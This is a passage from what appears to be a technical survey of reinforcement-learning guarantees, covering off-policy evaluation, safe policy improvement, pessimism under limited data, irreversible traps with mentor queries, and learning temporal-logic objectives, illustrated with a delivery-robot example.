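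In general, if no single ratio exceeds C, the number of runs that suffices grows like C^T (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*). The method therefore suits single decisions and small changes to a policy. If the new policy never makes an action more than 5% likelier than before, no weight over 20 steps exceeds about 2.7.

Two common refinements don't remove the problem. One weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, and the other divides by the sum of the weights. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the first can have a squared error on the order of 2^T, and that the second can need on the order of 2^T runs to reduce its error by a constant factor. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance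 Sampling* that the first refinement doesn't always reduce the variance.

### Deploying only when the bound is better

An estimate of a new policy's value is, by itself, a poor reason to replace a policy that works. In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed high-confidence policy improvement, which splits the records into two parts. The method uses the first part to find a promising new policy and the second to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's value. It returns the new policy only if the bound is above the old policy's value, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

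Suppose the delivery robot now picks a route at random, the short one 80% of the time and the long one 20%. Its value is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.916, which the firm knows from long use. The program proposes always taking the long route. The second part of the records has 1,000 runs, 200 of them by the long route, and 196 of those parcels arrived. Each long run has weight 5, so the estimate is 5 × 196/1,000 = 0.98. With n runs and a largest weight of 5, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives the bound

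0.98 − 5 × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.79, so the program returns "no solution found". With 10,000 runs and the same success rate, the bound is 0.919 and the program approves the change.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst possible spread of outcomes, and sharper bounds need fewer runs. In this example the firm could estimate the success rate directly from the 200 long runs, because four failures in 200 put it above 0.95 with 95% confidence. The firm could not do this for a 20-step policy that almost no recorded run matches.

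The guarantee is that a policy worse than the old one passes the test with probability at most δ. As with the plan checker, this doesn't bound the probability that a policy that passes is worse. If few of the proposed policies are better than the old one, most of those that pass may be worse, and each further proposal is another chance for a worse policy to pass.

In 2019 Thomas and other colleagues extended the idea to what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user sets one or more constraints on behaviour and a maximum probability of breaking each one. The algorithm must keep the probability of returning a solution that breaks a constraint within that limit, and it can return "no solution found" if necessary. The delivery firm could require that the new policy cause no more falls than the old one, which a test of parcels alone would not check.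 An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" meets the definition, so users also need evidence that their algorithm can find solutions with a realistic amount of data.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes published safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) in 2019. If the records contain too few examples of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action there exactly as often as the old one did. Among the other actions, it chooses whichever looks best in a model estimated from the records. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. Later versions allow small departures from the old policy, with stricter limits where there are fewer data.

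### Pessimism and data coverage

Offline reinforcement learning looks for the best policy it can find in a fixed set of records, without necessarily starting from an old one. Picking the highest estimate invites the same overestimates that planners suffer from with a learned model. Suppose the records show three routes:

| Route | Recorded runs | Success rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
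| Short | 10,000 | 90% | 89% |
| Long | 400 | 98% | 92% |
| Loading bay | 2 | 100% | 13% |

The loading bay has the highest estimate, based on two runs. UCB-VI would add a bonus for uncertainty and go there to collect more data. A learner with fixed records can't collect more, so it subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead and picks the route with the highest lower bound, which is the long one.

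This approach is called pessimism. If all the lower bounds hold, the chosen route is worse than any other route by at most the amount the learner underrated that other route. Jiang and Xie point out that the learner can therefore compete with the best of the well-recorded routes, even if the best route overall is not well recorded.

With many steps, the learner needs a lower bound for a whole policy. One method starts from a list of candidate value functions:

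- For each policy, keep every candidate that is consistent with the records.
- Score the policy by the lowest value that any remaining candidate gives it.
- Choose the policy with the highest score.

The quality of the result depends on the concentrability coefficient C, the usual measure of data coverage. To compute it for a policy, divide how often the policy would meet each combination of state and action by how often the combination appears in the data, and take the largest ratio. If a turn makes up 10% of a policy's steps but 0.1% of the records, C is at least 100. Up to a constant, the method loses at most

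(V/(1 − γ)) × √(C ln(|F||Π|/δ)/n)

compared with any policy on the list. Here V is the largest possible total reward, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, n is the number of recorded steps, and C belongs to the policy in the comparison. The data required grow in proportion to C. Without pessimism, the same formula needs the largest C of any policy on the list, because the learner might be misled by any of them. The theorem also assumes that the list F contains every policy's true value function, and is complete for the policy in the comparison.

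Counting states and actions can require far less data than matching whole runs. If the robot makes its 20 random left-or-right choices in a single state, C is at most 2 for every policy, although importance weights reach a million. If the choices lead to different places and so branch into a tree, C can also reach a million.

When C is infinite, the policy sometimes takes an action that was never recorded in that state. For example, two buildings might differ only in a shortcut that no recorded run has used. The shortcut always works in the first building and never works in the second, while the known route works half the time in both. The records from the two buildings look the same, so any learner takes the shortcut with the same probability p in both. Its success rate is 0.5(1 − p) below the best possible in the first building and 0.5p below in the second, so the gap is at least 0.25 in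 one of them, however many records the learner has. Steier therefore advises firms with poor coverage to report a range for a policy's value and delay deployment until they have more data.

Estimating the value of the shortcut without records of it requires a further assumption. For instance, if values are known to be linear in a few features, records of other corridors may determine the shortcut's value. With deep networks, developers often compute uncertainty from the last layer's features as if the linear theory applied, or penalise policies that depart from the recorded one. Jiang and Xie note that using the last layer's features this way breaks the guarantee, and that the usual penalty is too weak to keep a policy within the data.

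### Hidden causes of the recorded actions

All these methods, including cloning, can go wrong if the records leave out something that influenced both the action and the result. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise in the holiday season. A learner trained on records that omit the season may infer that raising prices increases sales.

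The same can happen to the delivery robot. Suppose the floor by the stairwell is wet on half of all days. The short route always works on dry days and works 80% of the time on wet ones, which averages to 90%. A dispatcher looks at the floor each morning and sends the robot the short way only if it is dry, but nobody records what she saw. The records then show 100% success on the short route and 98% on the long one. Each route has half the runs, so coverage looks excellent. A pessimistic learner with enough data will choose the short route every day, and the delivery success rate will fall from 99% to 90%. More records only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong success rate. Cloning the dispatcher also lowers the success rate, but only to 94%, because the clone has no data on whether the floor is wet and so picks a route at random, each half the time.

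No test on these records could reveal the hidden cause, because a building where the floor is always dry and the dispatcher tosses a coin would produce the same data. The firm can rule out a hidden cause by having the robot choose its route with a random number generator for a while, but that means experimenting again.

Without an experiment, the firm needs an outside assumption. Shao uses instrumental variables, which influence the action and affect the result only through that action. For airline tickets, the price of fuel could be the instrument, because it changes ticket prices for reasons unrelated to demand. But if expensive fuel also leads some drivers to fly instead, the method gives a wrong answer. The ticket records wouldn't reveal the error, because they don't show why anyone bought a ticket.

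## When mistakes cannot be undone

A learner that cannot settle a question from records can run an experiment, but some experiments allow only one attempt. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors that it cannot tell apart beforehand. Behind one door it will earn a reward of 1 on every later step, and behind the other it will always earn 0. Neither room has a way out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

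No algorithm can guarantee a good result here. Suppose an algorithm picks the left door with probability p. Compared with the best policy, its expected loss over T steps is about pT if Hell is on the left and about (1 − p)T if Hell is on the right. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so the average loss can stay at 0.5 per step however long the run lasts, whereas UCB-VI's average loss shrinks towards zero as episodes accumulate.

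### How standard guarantees avoid the problem

Most regret bounds assume that no mistake is permanent. UCB-VI's bound assumes that the environment resets after each episode, so a mistake can reduce reward only in the episode where it happens. Other bounds assume that the learner can get from every state to every other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake.

A less obvious way to get a guarantee despite irreversible mistakes is to measure regret only from the learner's current state onward. The PAC-MDP definition does this, and so does asymptotic optimality, which requires the value of the learner's policy to approach the best value still attainable. A robot stuck permanently at the bottom of a staircase therefore satisfies both definitions, because no policy could earn it more reward from there.

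Guarantees like these can lead to reckless exploration. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with episodic guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they sometimes explore at random. Suppose the delivery robot passes the stairwell 50 times a day and takes a random action 1% of the time, and one in four random actions leads onto the stairs. The robot would have about a 98% chance of falling within a month.

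The danger remains even if a learner explores less and less often. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied learners that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner can never stop testing unfamiliar courses of action, because any of them might lead to something better. They prove that any given event eventually either happens or becomes permanently out of the learner's reach. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself.

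The theorem assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, because a learner that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues also compare the no-traps assumption with the more familiar assumption that noise is bell-shaped. An algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for a world without traps may fail catastrophically if there are any.

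### Knowledge from outside

A learner cannot reliably avoid a trap using only what it learns by trial and error. If people can state exactly which actions are dangerous, the learner can explore the rest freely. This works for a stairwell marked on the map, but not for a danger that nobody thought of.

People can also give the learner a known safe policy, from which it departs only cautiously. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, note that the leading results of this kind also require the policy to be safe with some margin, the learner to observe how close it comes to breaking the safety rules, and somebody to reset it periodically.

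The third source of information is a mentor the learner can ask while it acts. Kosoy argues that people's knowledge of danger is often partly intuitive and hard to write down, so asking them is attractive. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one question to somebody who knows the building is enough. In a larger environment, the learner must also work out when to ask.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that this can be impossible. In their example, the learner receives a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and chooses one of two actions. Suppose the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which action is completely safe there. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe that changes gradually with the number and averages one in 40,000. The mentor always knows the safe action.

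If the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it asks none in at least 9,000 sections. About 900,000 steps fall in those sections, where the learner can only guess, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, although the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

The general theorem uses more and narrower sections as the run gets longer. If the number of questions the learner asks grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case chance of catastrophe tends to 1.

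The example depends on a mentor whose choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the added chance of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor can go to zero. That result covered only avoiding catastrophe, and they left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP without resets. The 2025 paper answers this question.

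### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

In the 2025 model, the learner has T steps, no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment. A state is a vector of n numbers, such as position, speed and battery charge. At each step the learner may ask what the mentor would do in the current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's, when both start from the same state and each then follows its own actions. A learner that enters Hell while the mentor would have entered Heaven therefore has a regret of T − 1.

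The central assumption is "local generalization", which means that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. If states s and s′ are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action for s′ in state s changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm one. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the numbers that describe the state must differ greatly between the two spots.

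The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a method for an easier problem into a method for a harder one:

1. From constant feedback to occasional questions. Suppose the learner only had to predict which of two actions the mentor would take, and saw the answer after every step. With 2²⁰ candidate policies, one of them the mentor's, it could follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each error eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 20 errors. The reduction asks about an average of k randomly chosen steps out of T and learns only from those. This raises the limit on the expected number of errors by a factor of T/k.
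2. From prediction to avoiding catastrophe. Before the learner follows a prediction, it looks for an earlier state within distance ε where it asked and the mentor took the same action. If there is none, it asks again. By local generalization, a wrong action now adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. The extra questions grow like 1/εⁿ, because the learner needs answers throughout the space, at a spacing of about ε.
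3. From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The learner never observes how risky its actions were, so the same guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One can therefore define catastrophe in terms of the learner's chance of leaving the course of events that the mentor's actions would have produced. The total chance of this is small, and leaving costs at most T, so the regret is at most about T times a small probability.

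Plaut and colleagues choose k and ε so that both the number of questions and the regret grow on the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

with an extra factor of log T for the regret. Both therefore grow more slowly than T, but only just when n is large. Ignoring the logarithm, average regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so halving it takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps. That is 16 times as many for n = 1 and about 4.2 million times as many for n = 10. The share of steps with questions falls at the same rate. Ignoring constants, it reaches 1% after 100 million steps for n = 1 and after 10⁴⁴ steps for n = 10.

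In 2012 Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent for environments that have infinitely many states but where every error is recoverable, so traps are not the main reason for this slowness. The number of questions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded advice from the mentor could considerably reduce the number of questions.

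The learner must also know a learnable class of policies that contains the mentor's. A finite list of policies is learnable. So is a rule with an unknown cut-off, such as "stop if the obstacle is closer than x metres", if the environment is random enough to prevent the next state from repeatedly landing right beside the cut-off. Finally, the learner must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. No existing method can do this.

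### A safe advisor who is not skilled

Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner does about as well as its mentor. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can end up much better than its advisor, provided the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value and takes the best action in each state with at least some small probability. For example, a courier who always avoids the stairs but otherwise steers at random would meet both conditions.

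The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It picks one at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. After a fixed number of steps it picks again. Before each action, the learner checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis not yet discarded. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise the advisor acts, and the learner updates its probabilities. As in KWIK learning, the learner acts alone only when the remaining hypotheses agree, though here they need to agree only that the action is safe.

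With a horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ), regret grows on the order of h^(3/4) and the number of delegated steps on the order of h^(1/4). Halving the average regret therefore takes a horizon 16 times as long. The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses N. In the worst case, even ignoring other factors, it guarantees nothing until h exceeds about N⁶, which is a trillion steps for 100 hypotheses.

The proof covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Kosoy has also acknowledged, in discussing a version of the method, that humans can't realistically be such reliable advisors. Assuming a reliable advisor also excludes an important use of AI, preventing catastrophes that people could not avoid by themselves.

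### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume much less about the environment. Their learner needs only a list of possible environments that includes the true one. The list may be infinite and could contain every environment that a computer can simulate.

A 95% pessimistic agent keeps its most probable models of the world, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds 95%. It scores each policy by its value in the worst of these models and follows the policy with the highest score. To decide whether to ask its mentor, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor. If the mentor would earn more reward in that world than the agent's worst-case score plus a random margin, the mentor acts. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability of asking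 goes to zero.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event E that is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, such as the robot entering a lift shaft. The list then includes a "twin" of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can distinguish the twin from the true world before E happens, so the ratio of their probabilities, c, stays fixed. While the twin is among the models the agent considers, any policy that immediately causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes E for the first time is at most

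(1 − β)/(c × w)

where β is the degree of pessimism and w the probability that the agent initially gives the true world. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, keeping this risk below 1% requires β = 0.99999.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it. But the theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unknown disaster will also avoid many harmless or useful novelties. The protection also ends once E has happened, for instance because the mentor caused it.

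A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor rather than just imitate it. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this learning takes, and the full calculation is feasible only for very simple lists of models. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's agent Mentee has similar guarantees in the limit on its reward and on how often it asks the mentor for help. It leaves exploration to the mentor and asks more often when it expects to learn more from the answer.

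### Whether traps give warning

Learning without a mentor might still be safe if there were enough warning of traps. *Computational complexity of RL with traps* mentions an online discussion in which Kosoy debated this with a commenter named Jessica. Kosoy suggested that learners may be able to explore the world in layers, so that by the time they reach a new danger, they have learned enough from earlier layers to avoid it. Evolution has tried new genes for billions of years without destroying all life, and early experimenters with electricity and chemistry did not know enough physics to be sure that they were safe.

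Jessica replied that most species have gone extinct, and that avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought because nobody can test theories of deterrence by starting one. Protecting the ozone layer from chemicals called CFCs also took scientific knowledge that no individual could have gained by trial and error. Kosoy answered that governments acted on CFCs only after some damage was visible, which fits the idea of a warning. Evolution's record is weak evidence because we could not observe it if our ancestors had died out.

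They also disagreed about what a learner should aim for. Jessica preferred an agent that does as well as possible on average under sensible initial beliefs, without a guarantee for each possible environment. This goal, called Bayes-optimality, still makes sense when there are traps. In the Heaven or Hell problem, it means accepting a 50% chance of Hell. Kosoy objected that such an agent may never correct a bad belief. If it thinks lifting its left arm might send it to Hell, it will never lift the arm and find out otherwise. Without traps, an efficient method called posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimality, but Kosoy suspected that no efficient method does so in general.

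Jessica listed reasons why many traps are avoidable. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, most effects of an action stay local and fade, and small systems can serve as models of large ones. Kosoy observed that several of these reasons amount to saying that humanity as a whole can reverse damage as long as nobody optimises too hard. A very capable system might break that condition. Plaut and colleagues suggest studying how an agent could learn from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. Their own model does not include such mistakes.

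### When the mentor is wrong

A guarantee that a learner will do nearly as well as its mentor is of little use if the mentor is unsafe. Suppose the courier has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrecking the robot on any day. She has only a 37% chance of going 1,000 days without wrecking it, and a learner that does nearly as well is no safer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

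In Kosoy's method, one lapse by the advisor can mislead the learner permanently. If the advisor takes the wet corridor once and gets through by luck, the learner rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never go there, possibly including the true one. The learner may then treat the corridor as safe.

It is safer for the mentor to choose the action than to approve the learner's choice. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches the learner and intervenes may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster. The same person, acting alone, would be unlikely to carry out that sequence by accident.

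*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tests what happens when a learner trusts data from a bad expert. In the worst case, data from an expert who usually picked at random among the wrong actions did not reduce regret. Data from an adversarial expert who rarely showed the best action made regret higher than it was without expert data, because it led the learner to believe it was in a different world.

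A learner can also treat the expert's answer as evidence and learn to correct it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proves that one such method's regret against the best available rule for asking and correcting grows no faster than about √T log T. If corrections bring a steady benefit, the method eventually does better than just following the expert. But the theorem assumes bounded loss in each round, so it does not cover an error that ends the run.

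## Goals stated as rules over time

Most of the guarantees so far concern total reward, and some requirements are awkward to express that way. The delivery robot's makers may want it never to enter the stairwell, or to keep returning to its charger. Engineers often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977 for checking computer systems. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, which is assumed to be endless. A policy's value is then the probability that its run makes the formula true.

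Three kinds of rule matter most here:

- Always avoid. "G not stairwell" means that the robot is never in the stairwell. G stands for "globally".
- Eventually reach. "F office" means that the robot gets to the office at some point. F stands for "finally".
- Keep returning. "G F charger" means that at every moment another visit to the charger lies ahead, so the robot visits it infinitely often.

Longer formulas combine these operators. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives the examples of "G up" for balancing a pole on a cart and "F G up" for swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there.

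In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out two advantages of stating a goal as a formula. A developer can check a finished policy against the formula separately from training, and the learner can have the formula from the start, whereas it has to discover rewards by exploring. Developers also use such formulas to build shields, which block unsafe actions while a system runs.

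### From a rule to an automaton

Suppose the robot must keep visiting both the depot and the charger. On any given square, the right move depends on which of the two it visited last, so the square alone is not enough to choose an action. An automaton supplies the missing memory. It is a small machine with a finite number of states that changes state according to what is true at each step, such as "at the depot". For this rule, three states are enough:

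- "depot next", which changes to "charger next" when the robot is at the depot
- "charger next", which changes to "round complete" when the robot is at the charger
- "round complete", from which the next round begins.

A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it passes through a marked state infinitely often. If the marked state is "round complete", the automaton accepts exactly the runs that visit both places infinitely often.

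The learner then works in a product MDP, where each state pairs a state of the robot with a state of the automaton, so the robot's 81 states become 243. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, note that a learner can work in the product without knowing any transition probabilities. After each step the robot takes, the learner updates the automaton's state and records the pair.

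A planner that knew the probabilities could solve the product MDP in two stages. It would first find every state from which some policy satisfies the rule with certainty, then maximise the probability of reaching one of those states. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain that the first stage depends only on which transitions are possible, so they concentrate on "eventually reach" as the core task for every LTL rule.

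### Why no fixed number of tries is enough

Suppose the robot can reach the office only through a door with two unlabelled buttons. A press usually does nothing, but with probability p, one button opens the door and the other drops the robot into a locked cellar. The robot knows neither p nor which button is which. It eventually reaches the office with probability 1 if it keeps pressing the right button, however small p is, and never reaches it if it keeps pressing the wrong one. During training, it may start again as often as it likes, unlike the robot in the Heaven or Hell problem.

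A single press that does something settles the question. But N presses all do nothing with probability (1 − p)^N, and then the robot can only guess. Whatever its method of guessing, it is wrong at least half the time for one of the two ways the buttons could be wired. Keeping the probability of failure to δ therefore requires ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about ln(1/(2δ))/p. With δ = 0.05, the robot needs about 230 presses if p is 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. A PAC guarantee must give a number of tries that depends only on the numbers of states and actions, ε and δ. Any such number is too small if p is small enough.

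Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every LTL formula that can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Formulas that can be, such as "stay upright for 100 steps", have a PAC guarantee. When they ran several published LTL learners with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the learners needed more samples as p got smaller.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that "always avoid" rules have no PAC guarantee. Suppose a robot can patrol either of two loops forever. One is safe, and on the other the robot falls once in a million rounds on average. The probability of never falling is 1 on the first loop and 0 on the second, but a model that confused the two would be wrong by only 0.000001 per round. By the simulation lemma, such an error has little effect over 20 steps, but the lemma's bound grows without limit as the run gets longer.

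PAC bounds for reward avoid the problem because such rare events barely affect expected reward. If an episode lasts 20 steps and p is one in a million, even the right button opens the door in only about 0.002% of episodes, so every policy's expected reward is within 0.00002 of the best.

### Why discounted reward is a poor substitute

A developer could give the robot a reward of 1 for reaching the office, discounted by a factor of γ for each step it takes. Suppose a lift gets there in one step 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down permanently, while a slow conveyor always gets there eventually but has only a 0.1% chance of arriving at each step. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is about 0.89 for the lift and 0.09 for the conveyor, so the robot learns to take the lift, although the conveyor is more likely to satisfy "eventually reach the office".

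Raising γ above about 0.99989 corrects the choice, but a slower conveyor would need a γ even closer to 1. Alur and colleagues prove that in some environments, no discounted reward gives the right policy for every possible set of transition probabilities, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Several published methods are correct once γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

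Average reward per step works better for two of the three rules. If the robot earns 1 on every step after it first reaches the office, its long-run average equals the probability that it gets there. "Always avoid" works the same way, with a reward of 1 on every step until the first violation. "Keep returning" is harder because the rule doesn't depend on how often the visits happen. Suppose each step at the charger earns 1. A policy that is certain to visit the charger once every 1,000 steps satisfies the rule with probability 1. Its average reward is far lower than that of a policy that stays at the charger in 90% of runs and never reaches it in the rest, even though the second policy satisfies the rule with probability only 0.9. Alur and colleagues show that any reward scheme based only on charger visits, and not adapted to the particular environment, fails in some environment.

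### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

A PAC guarantee becomes possible if the developer knows a suitable number about the environment, such as the lower bound on the smallest transition probability that Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger use in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019). If every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.01, the chance of missing any given outcome in 688 tries is below 0.001. A learner that has tried each action in a region that many times and seen no way out can therefore treat the region as closed. Earlier methods could take longer than the age of the universe on a system with a handful of states, while this one often gives reasonably precise results within minutes.

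The developer has to get the bound right. If the robot slips once in 1,000 tries, the same 688 tries will contain no slips about half the time, and the data then won't show that the assumed 0.01 was too high.

Perez and colleagues use a kind of mixing time, a measure of how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour, called the recurrence time. It is the number of steps T within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a region it will never leave and visited every state there twice. This must hold for every policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Their learner is optimistic, like UCB-VI, and treats any action it has tried too few times as certain to succeed. It plans on that basis, runs the plan for T steps and updates its counts. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

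For the two buttons, T is roughly ln(1/ε)/p, so a known T rules out a very small p. A developer who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper limit on T, but it may be too large to be useful. With 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 600 billion steps.

The third option is the expected conditional distance, which Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee introduced in 2024. It is the average number of steps to the goal among the runs that reach it. If a policy's average is 50, at most a tenth of its successful runs take longer than 500 steps. The learner can then treat the task as 500-step episodes, for which ordinary PAC methods work, and lose at most a tenth of the probability of success.

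"Keep returning" can require more knowledge than "eventually reach". Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, assume a simulator that can start from any state. Let B limit the average time before a run settles into its permanent region, and let p be a lower bound on certain transition probabilities. Ignoring logarithms, their method needs on the order of

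1/p + B/ε²

samples for each state and action. For "eventually reach", the second term alone is enough if the run ends at the goal. Wagner and colleagues prove that the 1/p cannot be avoided for "keep returning". A robot may already be in its permanent region, so that B is tiny, while its only way back to the charger is a transition that happens once in a million steps.

Their method also handles two rules together, such as reaching the office in as many runs as possible while avoiding the cellar in at least 90% of runs. Suppose the only door leads to either place with equal probability. A robot that decides at each step whether to go through, with the same nonzero probability each time, eventually does so and ends up in the cellar in half of runs. The best policy decides only once, at the start, and goes through the door with 20% probability. It reaches the office in 10% of runs and the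 cellar in another 10%.

### Halving the guesses

Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to know the smallest transition probability, because it guesses. At stage k it sets its guess for that probability, its permitted error ε and its permitted chance of failure δ all to 1/2^k. Each stage then has four steps:

1. Simulate many runs, mostly with the actions that looked best at the previous stage and sometimes with random ones, and count the outcomes.
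2. Look for groups of states where a run can stay forever. The learner accepts a group once it has tried the actions that stay inside often enough that an exit as likely as its guess would almost certainly have appeared. It merges the group into one state. Otherwise, two neighbouring squares could each keep an upper limit of 1 just because the other had one.
3. Calculate a lower and an upper limit on the probability of reaching the goal from each state. The learner deliberately underestimates each observed transition probability, then counts what is left over as failure for the lower limit and as success for the upper one.
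4. Output the policy that looks best by the upper limits, and go on to the next stage.

The proof that this eventually works also starts from the guess. Suppose the true smallest probability is 0.001. From stage 10 the guess is below it, so each stage outputs a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Only finitely many policies take a fixed action in each state, so the best value and the next best are separated by a gap. If the gap is 0.0001, ε is smaller than the gap from stage 14, so a policy within ε of the best is exactly optimal.

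The failure probabilities from stage 14 onwards add up to at most 1/2¹³, or about one in 8,000. Because the sum over all stages is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail and every policy output after some stage is optimal.

The user can't tell when that point has come, because it depends on the smallest probability and the gap, which are both unknown. The upper and lower limits can also agree on a wrong value. If the two buttons work once in a million presses, a learner at stage 10 may see neither do anything, conclude that the robot is stuck in front of the door forever, and set both limits to zero, although the true value is 1. A worst-case formula for the gap helps little. With 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in multiples of a tenth, it guarantees only that the gap is at least about 10⁻⁵⁸, which ε does not reach until stage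 193.

Palasamudram and colleagues tested the method on nine standard problems with between 7 and 27,766 states. Its policies settled within 0.01 of the best possible success rate on all nine, at stage 2 in the median case and stage 7 in the slowest. The number of samples ranged from 55 to 569 million. On one problem, the limits began to close only around stage 16, long after the policy had become optimal.

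These results don't test the theorem directly. The theorem requires an "astronomically large" number of simulations, in the paper's words, so the program used far fewer and added several shortcuts. Palasamudram and colleagues could also compare the policies with known optimal values, which a user with a new problem doesn't have.

In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) reran the program, this time measuring its estimate of the success probability, taken as the midpoint between its limits. After 36 hours, the gap between the limits had still not closed on seven of the nine problems. Their own algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount factor. It fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of dead ends at 0, and these values spread backwards through the other states. It also becomes optimal in the limit with probability 1, provided that no policy can run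 forever without reaching the goal or a dead end. The proof uses the expected time until a run ends where it would normally use a discount factor.

A version of Quasar that updates each run from its last step backwards came within 0.01 of the true value on all nine problems. On the six where the best success rate is 1, it needed between 5 and 215 samples. Part of this speed comes from the update rule, which replaces an untried action's estimate with the value of the next state. One successful run can therefore set the starting state's estimate to 1, whether the true value is 1 or 0.5. On a problem where the true value was 0.5, Quasar needed about 10 million samples. Three of the nine problems violated the assumption about wandering, so Chang and Bansal merged the regions that violated it before training.

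### Opponents and unbroken runs

In *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) study games in which two players take turns, one trying to reach a goal and the other to prevent it. No learner can succeed if its opponent is also hostile during training, because the opponent could always hand over the goal on its first move and the learner would find out nothing about the rest of the game. Asadi and colleagues therefore assume that both players cooperate in exploring. Each player runs its own learning algorithm and sees only the states where it has to move. If the players know a version of the expected conditional distance adapted to games, both find near-optimal strategies from a polynomial number of samples.

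Most of these methods also restart the environment during training. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method without restarts for rules that no finite period of bad behaviour can break. "Keep returning to the charger" is such a rule, because a robot that has not visited its charger for a year can still start returning to it.

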